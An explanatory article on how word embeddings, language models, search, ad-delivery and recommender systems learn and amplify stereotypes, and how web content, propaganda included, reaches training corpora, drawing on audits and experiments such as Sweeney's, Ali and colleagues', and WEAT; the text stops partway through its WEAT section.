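# How algorithms reinforce stereotypes and how propaganda enters AI training data

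## How models learn from text and how their output reaches the web

Algorithms reinforce stereotypes when they learn patterns from records of human behaviour and reproduce them in their public output. Search engines rank pages, advertising systems choose who sees a job ad, and chatbots write paragraphs about nurses, all using what people wrote or clicked on earlier. Some of that output influences what people write next, and developers train later systems on that writing. Researchers have audited parts of this cycle since 2013. A newer worry is that governments and political groups publish on the open web, where developers collect training text, so models can learn from their material too.

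A stereotype is a generalised belief about a social group, such as the belief that women are suited to nursing and men to engineering. In a model, it is a learned association between a group and a trait or role. Propaganda is content that someone makes or coordinates to advance a political actor's aims, and its statements may be true or false. For example, a ministry that publishes a hundred accurate articles about its harvests and none about its prisons is producing propaganda. Stereotypes can spread without coordination because millions of writers repeat them, whereas a propagandist can decide to publish far more at short notice.

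### Learning from neighbouring words

Both kinds of content get into a model because software can learn a good deal about a word from the words around it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a reader who has never met the word "ongchoi" but keeps finding it near garlic, rice and salty sauces. Spinach and chard appear near the same words, so ongchoi is probably a leafy green. Zellig Harris and other linguists in the 1950s named this idea the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

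A program can apply the idea by counting. It goes through a training corpus (the collection of text from which a model learns), looks at the few words on either side of each target word, and records what it finds there. These are some of the textbook's counts from Wikipedia:

| Word | Times near "pie" | Times near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 |

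Each row is a very simple word embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a word. With two numbers per word, one can draw every word as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with "pie" along one axis and "computer" along the other. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For words v and w it is

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂) / (√(v₁² + v₂²) × √(w₁² + w₂²))

The top of the fraction is large when both words have high counts in the same column. Dividing by the lengths of the arrows keeps a frequent word from looking similar to almost everything. For "cherry" and "information", the formula gives 8,860 / 1,469,667, or about 0.006, which means the arrows are almost at right angles. For "digital" and "information", the result is just under 1, and the angle is less than a tenth of a degree. Adding a third column, for the word "data", changes the results slightly, to 0.018 and 0.996.

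The words "she" and "he" can take the place of "pie" and "computer" in this example. If a corpus mentions engineers mostly near "he", the arrow for "engineer" leans towards "he", although no programmer wrote a rule about gender. The arithmetic cannot distinguish this association from the useful one between "digital" and "computer". The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines like these to check whether one group of words lies closer to pleasant words than another group does.

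Embeddings used in practice contain between 50 and 1,000 numbers, and programs usually learn them by prediction. The program word2vec starts with random numbers for every word. When "apricot jam" appears in the text, it adjusts the numbers so that "apricot" is a little closer to "jam" and a little further from randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". The text itself provides the correct answers, so nobody has to label it.

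A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training corrects it using the actual next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, list sentences from which a model could learn this way. "The square root of 4 is" teaches arithmetic, and the same procedure might teach the model to connect professors only with male pronouns if "he" follows "The professor said that" often enough. Large language models also still use word embeddings. *Distributional Semantics*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares the lowest layer of a large language model to a set of them, a kind of lexicon on which the rest of the network builds.

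### Why a bias needs a stated standard

Bias is a systematic tilt in a model's associations or outputs relative to some standard. Suppose an image search for an occupation returns 100 pictures, 40 of them of women, and the census shows that women hold 30 per cent of the jobs. The search shows too many women compared with the census, but too few compared with equal representation of the sexes. Both statements are correct, so readers can check a claim that the results are biased only if it names the standard used. The choice between the two standards is partly a moral one. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, makes the same point about formal definitions of fairness, which contain normative choices even when they look purely technical.

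No census or other official source gives a figure for how close "democracy" should lie to "stability" or "chaos". For the many words like this, researchers can use another corpus as the standard. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) does this with two Chinese encyclopedias. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, while Chinese-language Wikipedia posts edits immediately and the Chinese government blocks it. Yang and Roberts took embeddings that the same algorithm had learned from each encyclopedia and compared how close political words lay to positive and negative words. The comparison shows how far the two encyclopedias differ, whether or not Wikipedia is neutral. Since the algorithm is the same, the difference has to come from the text.

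### From web page to weights

A newspaper article that goes online on 1 June 2026 can enter a model's training data only after a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, has reached it. The best-known public crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that releases a new archive almost every month. According to its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl ran from 2 to 18 June and saved 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains. About 479 million of the addresses were new to Common Crawl. Each crawl covers only part of the web, so a later crawl may pick up the article, or Common Crawl may never find it. In 2025 Common Crawl told businesses that their content needs to be in AI training data if people are to keep finding it, so getting into that data is now an ordinary commercial aim as well as a propagandist's.

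Developers filter crawled web text before training on it. Most large companies keep their selection methods private, but a few teams publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one of these teams' models, from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners. Common Crawl text makes up about 76 per cent of that model's main training mix, based on the weights that *SwaFlow* (2026) lists for the same corpus.

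Early on, programs filter out spam, pages in unwanted languages, menus and other boilerplate, adult material, and text that a classifier rates as toxic or poor. If the article survives, the developers look for copies of it. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) explains that duplicates make models worse and encourage them to memorise passages. Its developers removed 11.6 per cent of their text as duplicates, mostly because several of their sources drew on Common Crawl and overlapped. Developers also look for near-copies; for academic PDFs, the Olmo 3 team looked for pairs of documents that were at least 75 per cent similar. A news agency story that forty sites reprint word for word should therefore shrink to one or a few copies, but forty thorough rewrites of it could all pass as separate documents.

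After removing duplicate pages, developers may repeat some of the remaining text in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and scored them for quality, and they got better results by repeating the best-scoring text than by applying a single cut-off. In one example they give, the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. They also included a larger share of science and software text, because small test models trained on such a mix did better on benchmarks. The newspaper article may therefore appear seven times, once, or not at all, depending on a classifier's quality score and on how much its subject helps with benchmark questions.

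The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Olmo 3 learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so an 800-token article makes up roughly one part in seven billion of that total. As the model predicts the article word by word, the training program slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The weights contain no record of which page changed them. One article probably has little effect if thousands of other pages cover the same events, but on an obscure subject it may be a large part of what the model learns from.

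In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses, and then on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has preferred one. This teaches the model to answer questions, refuse some requests and avoid slurs. Post-training adjusts the same weights as the earlier training, and it may weaken an association learned from the web or only make the model less likely to express it. One cannot tell which has happened from a polite answer alone.

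### Reading the page only when someone asks

A chatbot can also use the article without having trained on it. In retrieval, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question, often through a web search, and gives the model their text along with the question. The model then predicts its answer from both. Its weights do not change, and Jurafsky and Martin say that anything a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

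The difference matters most when the article is wrong. If a chatbot retrieved the error, the newspaper can correct the page, and searches should return the corrected version once the search engine refreshes its copy. The chatbot's operator can also block the site, and neither step involves training the model.

An error in the weights is much harder to remove. Correcting the page does not change a model that has already learned from it. The correction has to pass through a new crawl, a new corpus and a new training run, which can take years. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3's corpus dates from March 2023, although the model came out in late 2025, so the model could still learn a mistake that Wikipedia's editors fixed in April 2023. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, which is too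 much to spend on correcting one false sentence. Developers can instead train an existing model further on the right answer, but they then need to check that the correction holds when users phrase the question differently and that it has not made answers to other questions worse.

The same difference matters when interpreting chatbot tests. A false claim in an answer may come from the model's weights, from a page the system just found, or from neither, since models also make things up. If a chatbot repeats a propaganda site's story with web search switched on, the test shows that the search found the site or something like it, but gives very little evidence about the training data.

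### Learning from clicks

Recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what a user sees, learn more from behaviour than from text. They record clicks, views and purchases, train a model to predict what each user will click on, show the items with the highest predictions, and record the new clicks. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a cycle of user, data and model. Its weak point is that people can click only on what the system has shown them. If two articles are equally appealing, and one reader in twenty clicks on each, a system that shows one to 1,000 readers and the other to 100 will record 50 clicks against 5. A model that treats raw clicks as a measure of appeal will then give the first article even more exposure in the next round. Rank has a similar effect, because users see the top of a list first and tend to trust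 it. Chen and colleagues judge bias against the preferences that would appear if the data covered all pairs of users and items evenly. Developers can get closer to that standard by showing some items at random, though this gives some users worse recommendations.

### Four links

Model output reaches the web when someone posts a product description that a chatbot wrote. It can also influence what people write, as when a journalist writes an article based on the first page of search results, where a ranking algorithm helped choose the sources. Crawlers collect both pages, and neither needs a label showing that an algorithm was involved. Developers can also train models on synthetic text, which software has generated or reworked, without collecting it from the web. Such text makes up more than half of the text in Olmo 3's midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining.

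Together these processes could form a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data from which it, or a later system, learns. The loop has four links:

1. Text shapes models.
2. Models shape what people see.
3. What people see shapes what they believe and publish.
4. The text they publish trains later models.

Propaganda enters the text from outside. A state news agency would keep publishing even if chatbots influenced no readers, and its articles could still reach a training corpus.

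*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) finds that loops in automated decision-making can reinforce a bias, keep it going or even reduce it. In a simplified calculation, if each of the four links passes on a fixed share of a tilt, the product of those shares, G, determines whether the tilt grows or fades. If every link passes on 80 per cent, G is about 0.41, and the tilt loses more than half its strength with every turn. At 110 per cent per link, G is about 1.46 and the tilt grows. If propaganda also adds a fixed amount p on each turn and G is below 1, the tilt settles at p / (1 − G), which is about 1.7 times p when G is 0.41. A steady outside source can therefore maintain a tilt that would fade if the loop were left alone. Real links are not constant and may differ between stereotypes, but the calculation shows that three strong links cannot make up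 for a fourth that passes on almost nothing.

Each link therefore needs its own evidence. To show that text shapes models, researchers can train the same kind of model on different corpora and compare the results. To find out what output people see, they can audit live systems, where results may vary with the user, the place and the day. Testing for effects on belief requires experiments that randomly assign some people to see altered output. Testing for effects on publishing also requires checking what those people later write, since people can change their minds without posting about it. To show that the affected text returns to training and influences models, researchers have to find it in a later corpus and show that a model trained with it behaves differently from one trained without it.

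## Search, advertising and recommender systems since 2013

In 2012, a Google search for the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney could bring up an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The ad came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records but had no arrest record under that name. It did have one for the name Kristen Sparrow, but a search for that name brought up no Instant Checkmate ad. Because these results could have been coincidence, Sweeney tested the pattern on 2,184 names in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013).

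She started with 63 first names given mainly to Black babies or mainly to white babies, nearly all taken from earlier studies of birth records. She then found real people online with those first names and searched for each full name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site where Google supplied the ads. Judging by photographs of the people, the first names indicated race correctly 88 per cent of the time for the Black-identifying names and 96 per cent for the white-identifying ones.

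On reuters.com, about 60 per cent of the Instant Checkmate ads for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 48 per cent for white-identifying names. Sweeney's headline figure, that a Black-identifying name was 25 per cent more likely to get such an ad, comes from this gap. The rate varied a lot between individual names: it was 86 per cent for DeShawn and 23 per cent for Jill, but 81 per cent for Dustin, a name that mostly white parents choose. On google.com, nearly all of the company's ads suggested an arrest, whatever name was searched, and the bigger difference was in which names got an ad at all. Black-identifying names made up 38 per cent of Sweeney's sample and received 85 per cent of the ads.

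This pattern could have arisen without anyone intending it. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an ad for the same search. Google's system showed them equally often at first, then gave more weight to the version that attracted the most clicks. If people searching for someone named DeShawn clicked on "Arrested?" slightly more often than people searching for someone named Jill, the system would show it more often for DeShawn, and the ads would reproduce the prejudice of the people clicking. However, Instant Checkmate could also have supplied the arrest wording more often for Black-identifying names. Its founders told Sweeney that they had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. She could not check this or see the click records, so although her audit is good evidence of what people saw in 2012, it is weak evidence of the cause, which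 she left open.

### A search about race and crime

Safiya Noble, a scholar of information studies, made a broader case against search engines in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). Her best-known example is a search for "black girls", which around 2011 returned pornography on the first page of Google's results. She also discusses the white man who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. According to a manifesto attributed to him, his beliefs began with a Google search for "black on white crime". It led him to propaganda on the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, where he found page after page about killings of white people by Black people. Noble objects that the search did not lead him to crime statistics, which show that white people commit most murders of white Americans.

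The murderer found both the stereotype of Black criminality and a political group's propaganda through the same results page. The group could mislead people without inventing anything, by choosing which facts to report. Still, the case is weak evidence about algorithms, because it relies on his own account of how he came to his views, and nobody knows what he would have believed without the search. People who promote this stereotype also tend to use the phrase he searched for, "Black on white crime", so even a ranking program with no racial bias of its own would probably have matched it to their pages, especially if few reliable pages used the phrase (a situation researchers now call a data void).

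### Who gets to see a job ad

Sweeney could observe ads but not control them. Researchers had to buy ads themselves to find out why a platform shows an ad to one person and not another. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads.

Advertising on Facebook has two stages. The advertiser first writes the ad, sets a budget and chooses which users are eligible to see it. Facebook then decides which of those users see it by holding an auction each time there is a space to fill. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also estimates how relevant each ad is to the user. Public criticism had focused on the first stage, because advertisers had been able to exclude some ethnic groups from housing ads. Ali and colleagues kept the first stage constant so that any differences in who saw the ads had to arise in the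 second.

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, from lumberjack to artificial intelligence developer. Each job had five versions of the ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person. They ran all the ads for the same 24 hours, with the same eligible audience and bidding strategy, and told Facebook to aim for clicks. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from the region where each person saw the ad. They had used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to choose white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others.

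The job ads reached very different audiences. The audience for the lumberjack ads was about 90 per cent male and more than 70 per cent white. Women made up up to 85 per cent of the audience for supermarket cashier ads, and Black users made up to 75 per cent of the audience for taxi driver ads. Janitor ads went mostly to women and mostly to Black users. These audiences are compared with one another because a single audience that is 60 per cent male could simply mean that more men were online that day. That cannot explain why two ads running at the same time reached such different people.

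Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook shows an ad evenly at first and then adjusts according to who clicks on it. They made pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that a person sees a blank white square but a program can still read the picture. When the eligible audience was all US users, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached about 60 per cent men and those with feminine pictures about 45 per cent, whether or not the picture was visible. The skew was there from the start of the ads' run. Users cannot have reacted to a picture they could not see, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested, probably from people's past clicks.

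A different explanation doesn't involve stereotypes. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports a test of a Facebook ad in 191 countries. The ad offered "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and was targeted at both men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with men seeing the ad 45 per cent more often than women.

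Lambrecht and Tucker found no support for the obvious explanations of why fewer women than men saw the ad. Women clicked on 0.167 per cent of the ads they saw and men on 0.131 per cent. Women also used Facebook at least as much as men did, so the platform had enough chances to show them the ad. Lambrecht and Tucker compared the number of people reached with World Bank figures and found that the gap was not generally larger in countries where fewer women work or go to school. A larger gap there would have suggested that the algorithm had picked up sexism from the country around it.

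They favour price as the explanation. Suppose a careers website will pay up to 20 cents for a click from either a man or a woman, while a clothes shop will pay 15 cents for a man's click and 25 cents for a woman's. If everything else is equal, the careers ad wins the auction for the man and loses the one for the woman. Facebook's own suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, with the difference concentrated among women of roughly the ages that missed the ad. In data from an online shop, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their basket, which may explain the higher price.

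This would mean that a shop selling coat racks can affect which women hear about engineering jobs, even if neither advertiser nor Facebook has any view about women and engineering. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence for this explanation suggestive, because they could not see the auctions. They also ran similar ads on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, and men saw more of them on every platform. But men on Instagram were also about twice as likely to click, so an ad system that learned from clicks could have contributed to the difference there.

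Ali and colleagues confirmed that budget affects who sees an ad. Their ads with very low budgets reached audiences that were more than 55 per cent male, while the same ads with high budgets reached audiences that were less than 45 per cent male. But price alone cannot explain why their cashier ads went overwhelmingly to women. All the job ads faced the same rival bidders, so the higher price of reaching women should have skewed them all towards men to about the same degree. It seems that the price of women's attention affects all ads, and that Facebook's predictions also push each ad towards the group that stereotypically does the job.

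An advertiser who notices the imbalance cannot easily correct it. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, which would have let them buy more views by women. Facebook refused the ads because its rules, which exist to comply with US discrimination law, forbid excluding one sex from job ads.

### Rulings against Meta

European equality bodies have since ruled on this kind of delivery. Their cases grew out of tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which bought Facebook ads for real jobs in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, as KVIA reported. Men saw 90.9 per cent of the ads for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6 per cent of those for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The ads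 used gender-neutral pictures and wording, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann said in an interview in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), so a picture of a man in the ad cannot have caused the skew.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had engaged in prohibited indirect discrimination, which means using a practice that looks neutral but puts people of one sex at a disadvantage. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reported that the Institute held Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Meta rejected the French ruling the following month (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's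 ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

The rulings show that the pattern in the 2019 research still existed in 2023 and extended beyond the United States. They reveal less about the cause. In the Dutch case, the test results created a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to rebut, so the Institute did not need to determine how much of the skew came from past clicks and how much from prices.

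### From the results page to people's beliefs

A woman who never sees a job ad may not apply, but the ad has not changed what she thinks. Image search results could change what people think, because someone who looks up an unfamiliar job might treat the pictures as a sample of the people who do it.

In *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main languages of 37 countries and found a larger share of men in the results for countries with more gender inequality. They then showed nearly 400 Americans what looked like image results for four obscure occupations, such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (someone who cuts gems). Some participants saw about nine men for every woman, as in the results from the more unequal countries, and others saw equal numbers. Those who saw mostly men were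 more inclined to think of the job as a man's and to choose a man when asked to hire someone.

Hardly anyone has a settled idea of what a peruker looks like, so the pictures in this experiment could have a clear effect. The choice of unfamiliar jobs is also the experiment's main limit, because people who have met dozens of nurses should be harder to influence.

*Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (Guilbeault et al., 2024) compared how images and text associate gender with 3,495 social categories, such as "banker" and "nurse". Across more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, gender associations were stronger than in text from the same sites. Women also appeared less often in the images than census figures or public opinion would suggest. In an experiment, about 450 Americans looked up occupations on Google, some using image search and others looking for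 written descriptions. Afterwards, those who had searched for images associated the occupations more strongly with one sex, and a test three days later still found a difference. Guilbeault has since extended this work to age and to language models in a 2025 study.

This setup is closer to ordinary life, since participants ran their own Google searches. It compares images with text, so it shows that the format matters but does not measure how much Google's ranking adds to the bias already present in the photographs people put online.

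*The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) combines measurements of real search results with experiments on the same topic. In August 2023 the researchers searched Google Images for the names of 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries, adding the word "person" in the local language to get pictures of people rather than buildings. Amazon software then estimated the sex of each of the 58,343 people in the pictures.

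Women made up 29.2 per cent of the people in the image results for lower or single chambers of parliament and 28.1 per cent for upper chambers. On average, the images slightly overrepresented women, who held 26.7 per cent of parliamentary seats worldwide. A larger audit in March 2024, covering 152,098 images for 11 countries, also found that women made up well under half of the people shown.

Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that the results largely mirror women's presence in politics. That seems right on average, but the results are a poor guide to particular countries. The share of women in the pictures differed significantly from their share of seats in 41 of the 84 chambers, and was too low in 20 and too high in 21. In the second audit, each extra percentage point of women in a chamber went with only half a point more in the pictures. Errors in both directions cancel out in a worldwide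 average, but they still affect searches for individual chambers such as the US Senate, where women's share of the pictures was 5.8 points below their share of seats.

In the first experiment, 607 people in the United States and Britain spent at least 20 seconds looking at a mock page of Google results for their country's lower house. Half saw equal numbers of men and women, and half saw about one woman for every nine men. All of them estimated the share of women in the chamber before and after. The final estimates of those who saw the lopsided page were 10.9 percentage points too low on average, while those who saw the balanced page were almost exactly right. A second experiment, with 781 Americans, found an effect of similar size for whichever group was missing from the page, women or nonwhite politicians.

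These effects are large, but the lopsided page was much more extreme than what the audits found. Cutting the share of women on the page from half to a tenth lowered people's estimates by about 11 points, or a little over a quarter of a point for each point cut. If the effect is proportional, the 5.8-point shortfall for the US Senate would lower a searcher's estimate by roughly a point and a half. That may still matter when millions of people search, but most voters' guesses are probably already off by more than that.

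Rohrbach and colleagues also asked whether a woman could win an election as easily as a man. By their calculation, the lopsided page shifted answers by −0.17 on a scale from −5 to +5 through its effect on people's estimates of women's share. This calculation assumes that nothing else links the two answers. Someone who is generally pessimistic about women in politics might give low answers to both questions, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that the page affected the estimates themselves.

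All three experiments support the claim that image results can change beliefs or choices, at least for a while. None of them tracked what participants later wrote or posted, so they do not show whether changed beliefs affect what people publish.

### Three rounds of clicks

Clicks on a recommender system's suggestions become new data for the system, so a feedback loop can form without anyone writing an essay or blog post. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated how such a loop could develop over time, using MovieLens, a public collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. Men made up 72 per cent of the users and supplied 75 per cent of the ratings.

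Each round of the simulation went as follows:

1. Train a recommender on 80 per cent of the current ratings.
2. Produce a ranked list of films for every user.
3. Pick a film from each list at random, with films near the top more likely to be chosen.
4. Estimate the rating the user would give that film, and add it to the user's record if the film is not already there.

The records then went into the next round, and this continued for 20 rounds. The probability of choosing a film was proportional to e^(α × rank), where α is negative. If α is −0.5, for example, the films ranked first, second and third have weights of 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. Mansoury and colleagues ran the simulation with three recommenders. One offered each user the most popular films they had not yet seen, another looked for users with similar ratings, and the third learned a compact description of each user and film.

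The first measure of bias was the average popularity of the films in the data. Suppose the data contain N ratings, and K new ones come in from recommendations. If the recommended films are more popular than the average in the data by an amount θ, the average rises by

K × θ / (N + K)

With 1,000 ratings, 100 new ones and a θ of 20, the average rises by about 1.8. The next round starts from this higher average, which keeps rising as long as θ stays above zero. In the simulation, the recommended films did become more popular over the rounds for all three recommenders. The share of films that appeared on anyone's list shrank.

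An invented example shows why this could affect men and women differently. A film site has a record of 75 clicks by men, 60 of them on thrillers, and 25 clicks by women, 5 of them on thrillers. All the other clicks are on romances. Thrillers lead by 65 clicks to 35, so the site recommends thrillers to everyone. In each round, men add 15 clicks and women add 5, and everyone clicks on what the site recommends.

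| | Thrillers in men's record | Thrillers in women's record | Thrillers in all clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 of 75 (80%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 65% |
| Round 1 | 75 of 90 (83%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 71% |
| Round 2 | 90 of 105 (86%) | 15 of 35 (43%) | 75% |
| Round 3 | 105 of 120 (88%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 78% |

After three rounds, the women appear to like thrillers as much as romances. Their tastes may not have changed, since they were watching thrillers that the site showed them.

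Mansoury and colleagues measured this sort of drift using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. For each genre, one takes its share in the first set and multiplies it by the logarithm of that share divided by the share in the second set, then adds up the results. Two identical sets give zero. In the example, the divergence between the women's starting record and their record after round 3 is

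0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

The same calculation for the men gives about 0.02. The divergence between men's and women's records falls from 0.83 to 0.32, so the site has become worse at distinguishing between them.

The simulation showed the same pattern with 18 film genres. Men's and women's records grew more alike, and women's moved further from their starting point. They approached the tastes of the whole starting population, which were mostly men's tastes because men had supplied most of the ratings. The mechanism doesn't depend on gender, so men's records would probably drift more on a site where women supplied most of the ratings. Record length may also matter. Men had rated 174 films on average and women 144, so the same number of new films would change a woman's record slightly more.

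This finding may not apply to real audiences. Mansoury and colleagues had no access to a live platform, and they are clear that their simulation changes only the system's record of people's tastes. The simulated users' chance of choosing a film also depends only on its place in the list, so a woman who dislikes thrillers is as likely as anyone else to choose the one at the top. In the invented example, if the women had clicked on nothing, their record would have stayed at 20 per cent. If they had looked for romances, it would have fallen below that. The simulation shows that a loop can amplify a majority's tastes when users follow the rankings, but it does not measure how closely real users follow them.

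Research on film and book recommendations for young people has a similar limit. In *Mirror, Mirror*, Ungruh and colleagues (2025) found stereotypes among the top-ranked items in recommendations that may reach children. A recommender can therefore show children stereotypes, but it would take a study of children to learn whether they choose those items and whether their beliefs change if they do.

### What users choose for themselves

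Field evidence on ranking is easier to find for politics than for gender or race. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied about 800 Twitter users in early 2023, comparing the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected for each user with those the user would have seen in a newest-first feed. The algorithm favoured tweets likely to get a reaction, such as a like or a reply. Among political tweets, 46 per cent of those it selected expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38 per cent in the newest-first feed. Users said the selected tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

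The algorithm gave users what they wanted in the sense that it followed their past reactions, but the users Milli and colleagues surveyed did not prefer the political tweets it picked. People may react to a tweet because it makes them angry, and a system that counts reactions cannot detect that they would rather not have seen it. This undermines the defence that ranking by engagement simply gives people what they choose. The study also shows that the ranking rule changes which tweets people see even when they follow the same accounts.

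In *Users Choose to Engage with More Partisan News than They Are Exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) recorded what Google showed several hundred Americans around the elections of 2018 and 2020, and which websites those people visited. The news sites they visited were more partisan than the ones in their search results, which is evidence against the idea that Google was leading them towards partisan news. Much of the partisan tilt in the news they visited seems to have come from their own habits, including which sites they went to without using Google.

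Users' choices also matter in the advertising studies, but their role varies. Women clicked on Lambrecht and Tucker's careers ad more often than men did, so a lack of interest among women cannot explain why Facebook showed it to fewer of them. On Instagram, however, men clicked more often. For Sweeney's ads, readers' clicks are one of several possible causes of the pattern she found. An estimate of how much users contribute on one platform therefore does not necessarily apply to another.

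A platform may have to prevent discrimination even when its users contribute to it. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes a 2023 case before the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, suspected its own matching algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users. If such an algorithm learns from whom people like, it can pass on their racial preferences without being instructed to. The Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination.

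## Stereotypes in word embeddings, 2016 to 2019

Researchers could not look inside the ad and search systems they audited, but they could examine word embeddings directly. Google had released a set, trained with word2vec on Google News articles, that represented each of three million English words and phrases as 300 numbers. Anyone could download it and measure whether "nurse" was closer to "she" or to "he".

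Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, searched a word embedding systematically for gender stereotypes and found many, even though professional journalists had written much of its training text. Simple counts of word pairs would have missed some of them. For example, "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse" because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume, so by that count nursing would look like a man's job. The embedding still places "nurse" nearer to the words for women because it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears.

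### A direction for gender

Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "queen", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic. In the Google News embedding, the same arithmetic gave "homemaker" as the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?"

A single pair of words is an unreliable measure of gender, since "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and calculated the difference within each pair. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the main direction in which these differences varied. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they called it the gender direction. A word's position along it is a number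 that shows how strongly the word is associated with women or men.

On the simpler line from "he" to "she", the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protege. To test whether these positions matched people's views, the researchers asked ten American crowd workers to label each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The ranking based on the workers' labels matched the ranking along the line clearly but only moderately, with a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

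The crowd workers also judged analogies. A program searched for pairs of words whose difference was nearly parallel to the one between "she" and "he", and kept only pairs that were fairly close in meaning. Ten workers then judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. At least five of the ten called 29 pairs (19 per cent) stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. At least five called 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king. Because the program had searched for gendered pairs and the workers saw only the highest-scoring ones, the 19 per cent can't be used to estimate how much of the embedding, or of the news, is sexist.

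### The Word Embedding Association Test

At about the same time, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, to word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. In the original test, people sort words into categories while a computer times them, and most are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. The researchers replaced reaction times with the cosine similarity between word vectors, using an embedding that the GloVe program had learned from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text.

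Their test, WEAT, needs four lists of words. X and Y are the target words, such as men's jobs and women's jobs, and A and B are the attribute words, such as male terms and female terms. The association score of one target word w is

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The test statistic is the sum of these scores over X minus their sum over Y. These invented figures show how it works with two words in each target list:

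| Target word | Average cosine with male terms | Average cosine with female terms | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer (X) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| carpenter (X) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| nurse (Y) | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| librarian (Y) | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The scores in X add up to 0.20 and those in Y to −0.30, so the statistic is 0.50. The effect size, d, makes results comparable between lists of different lengths:

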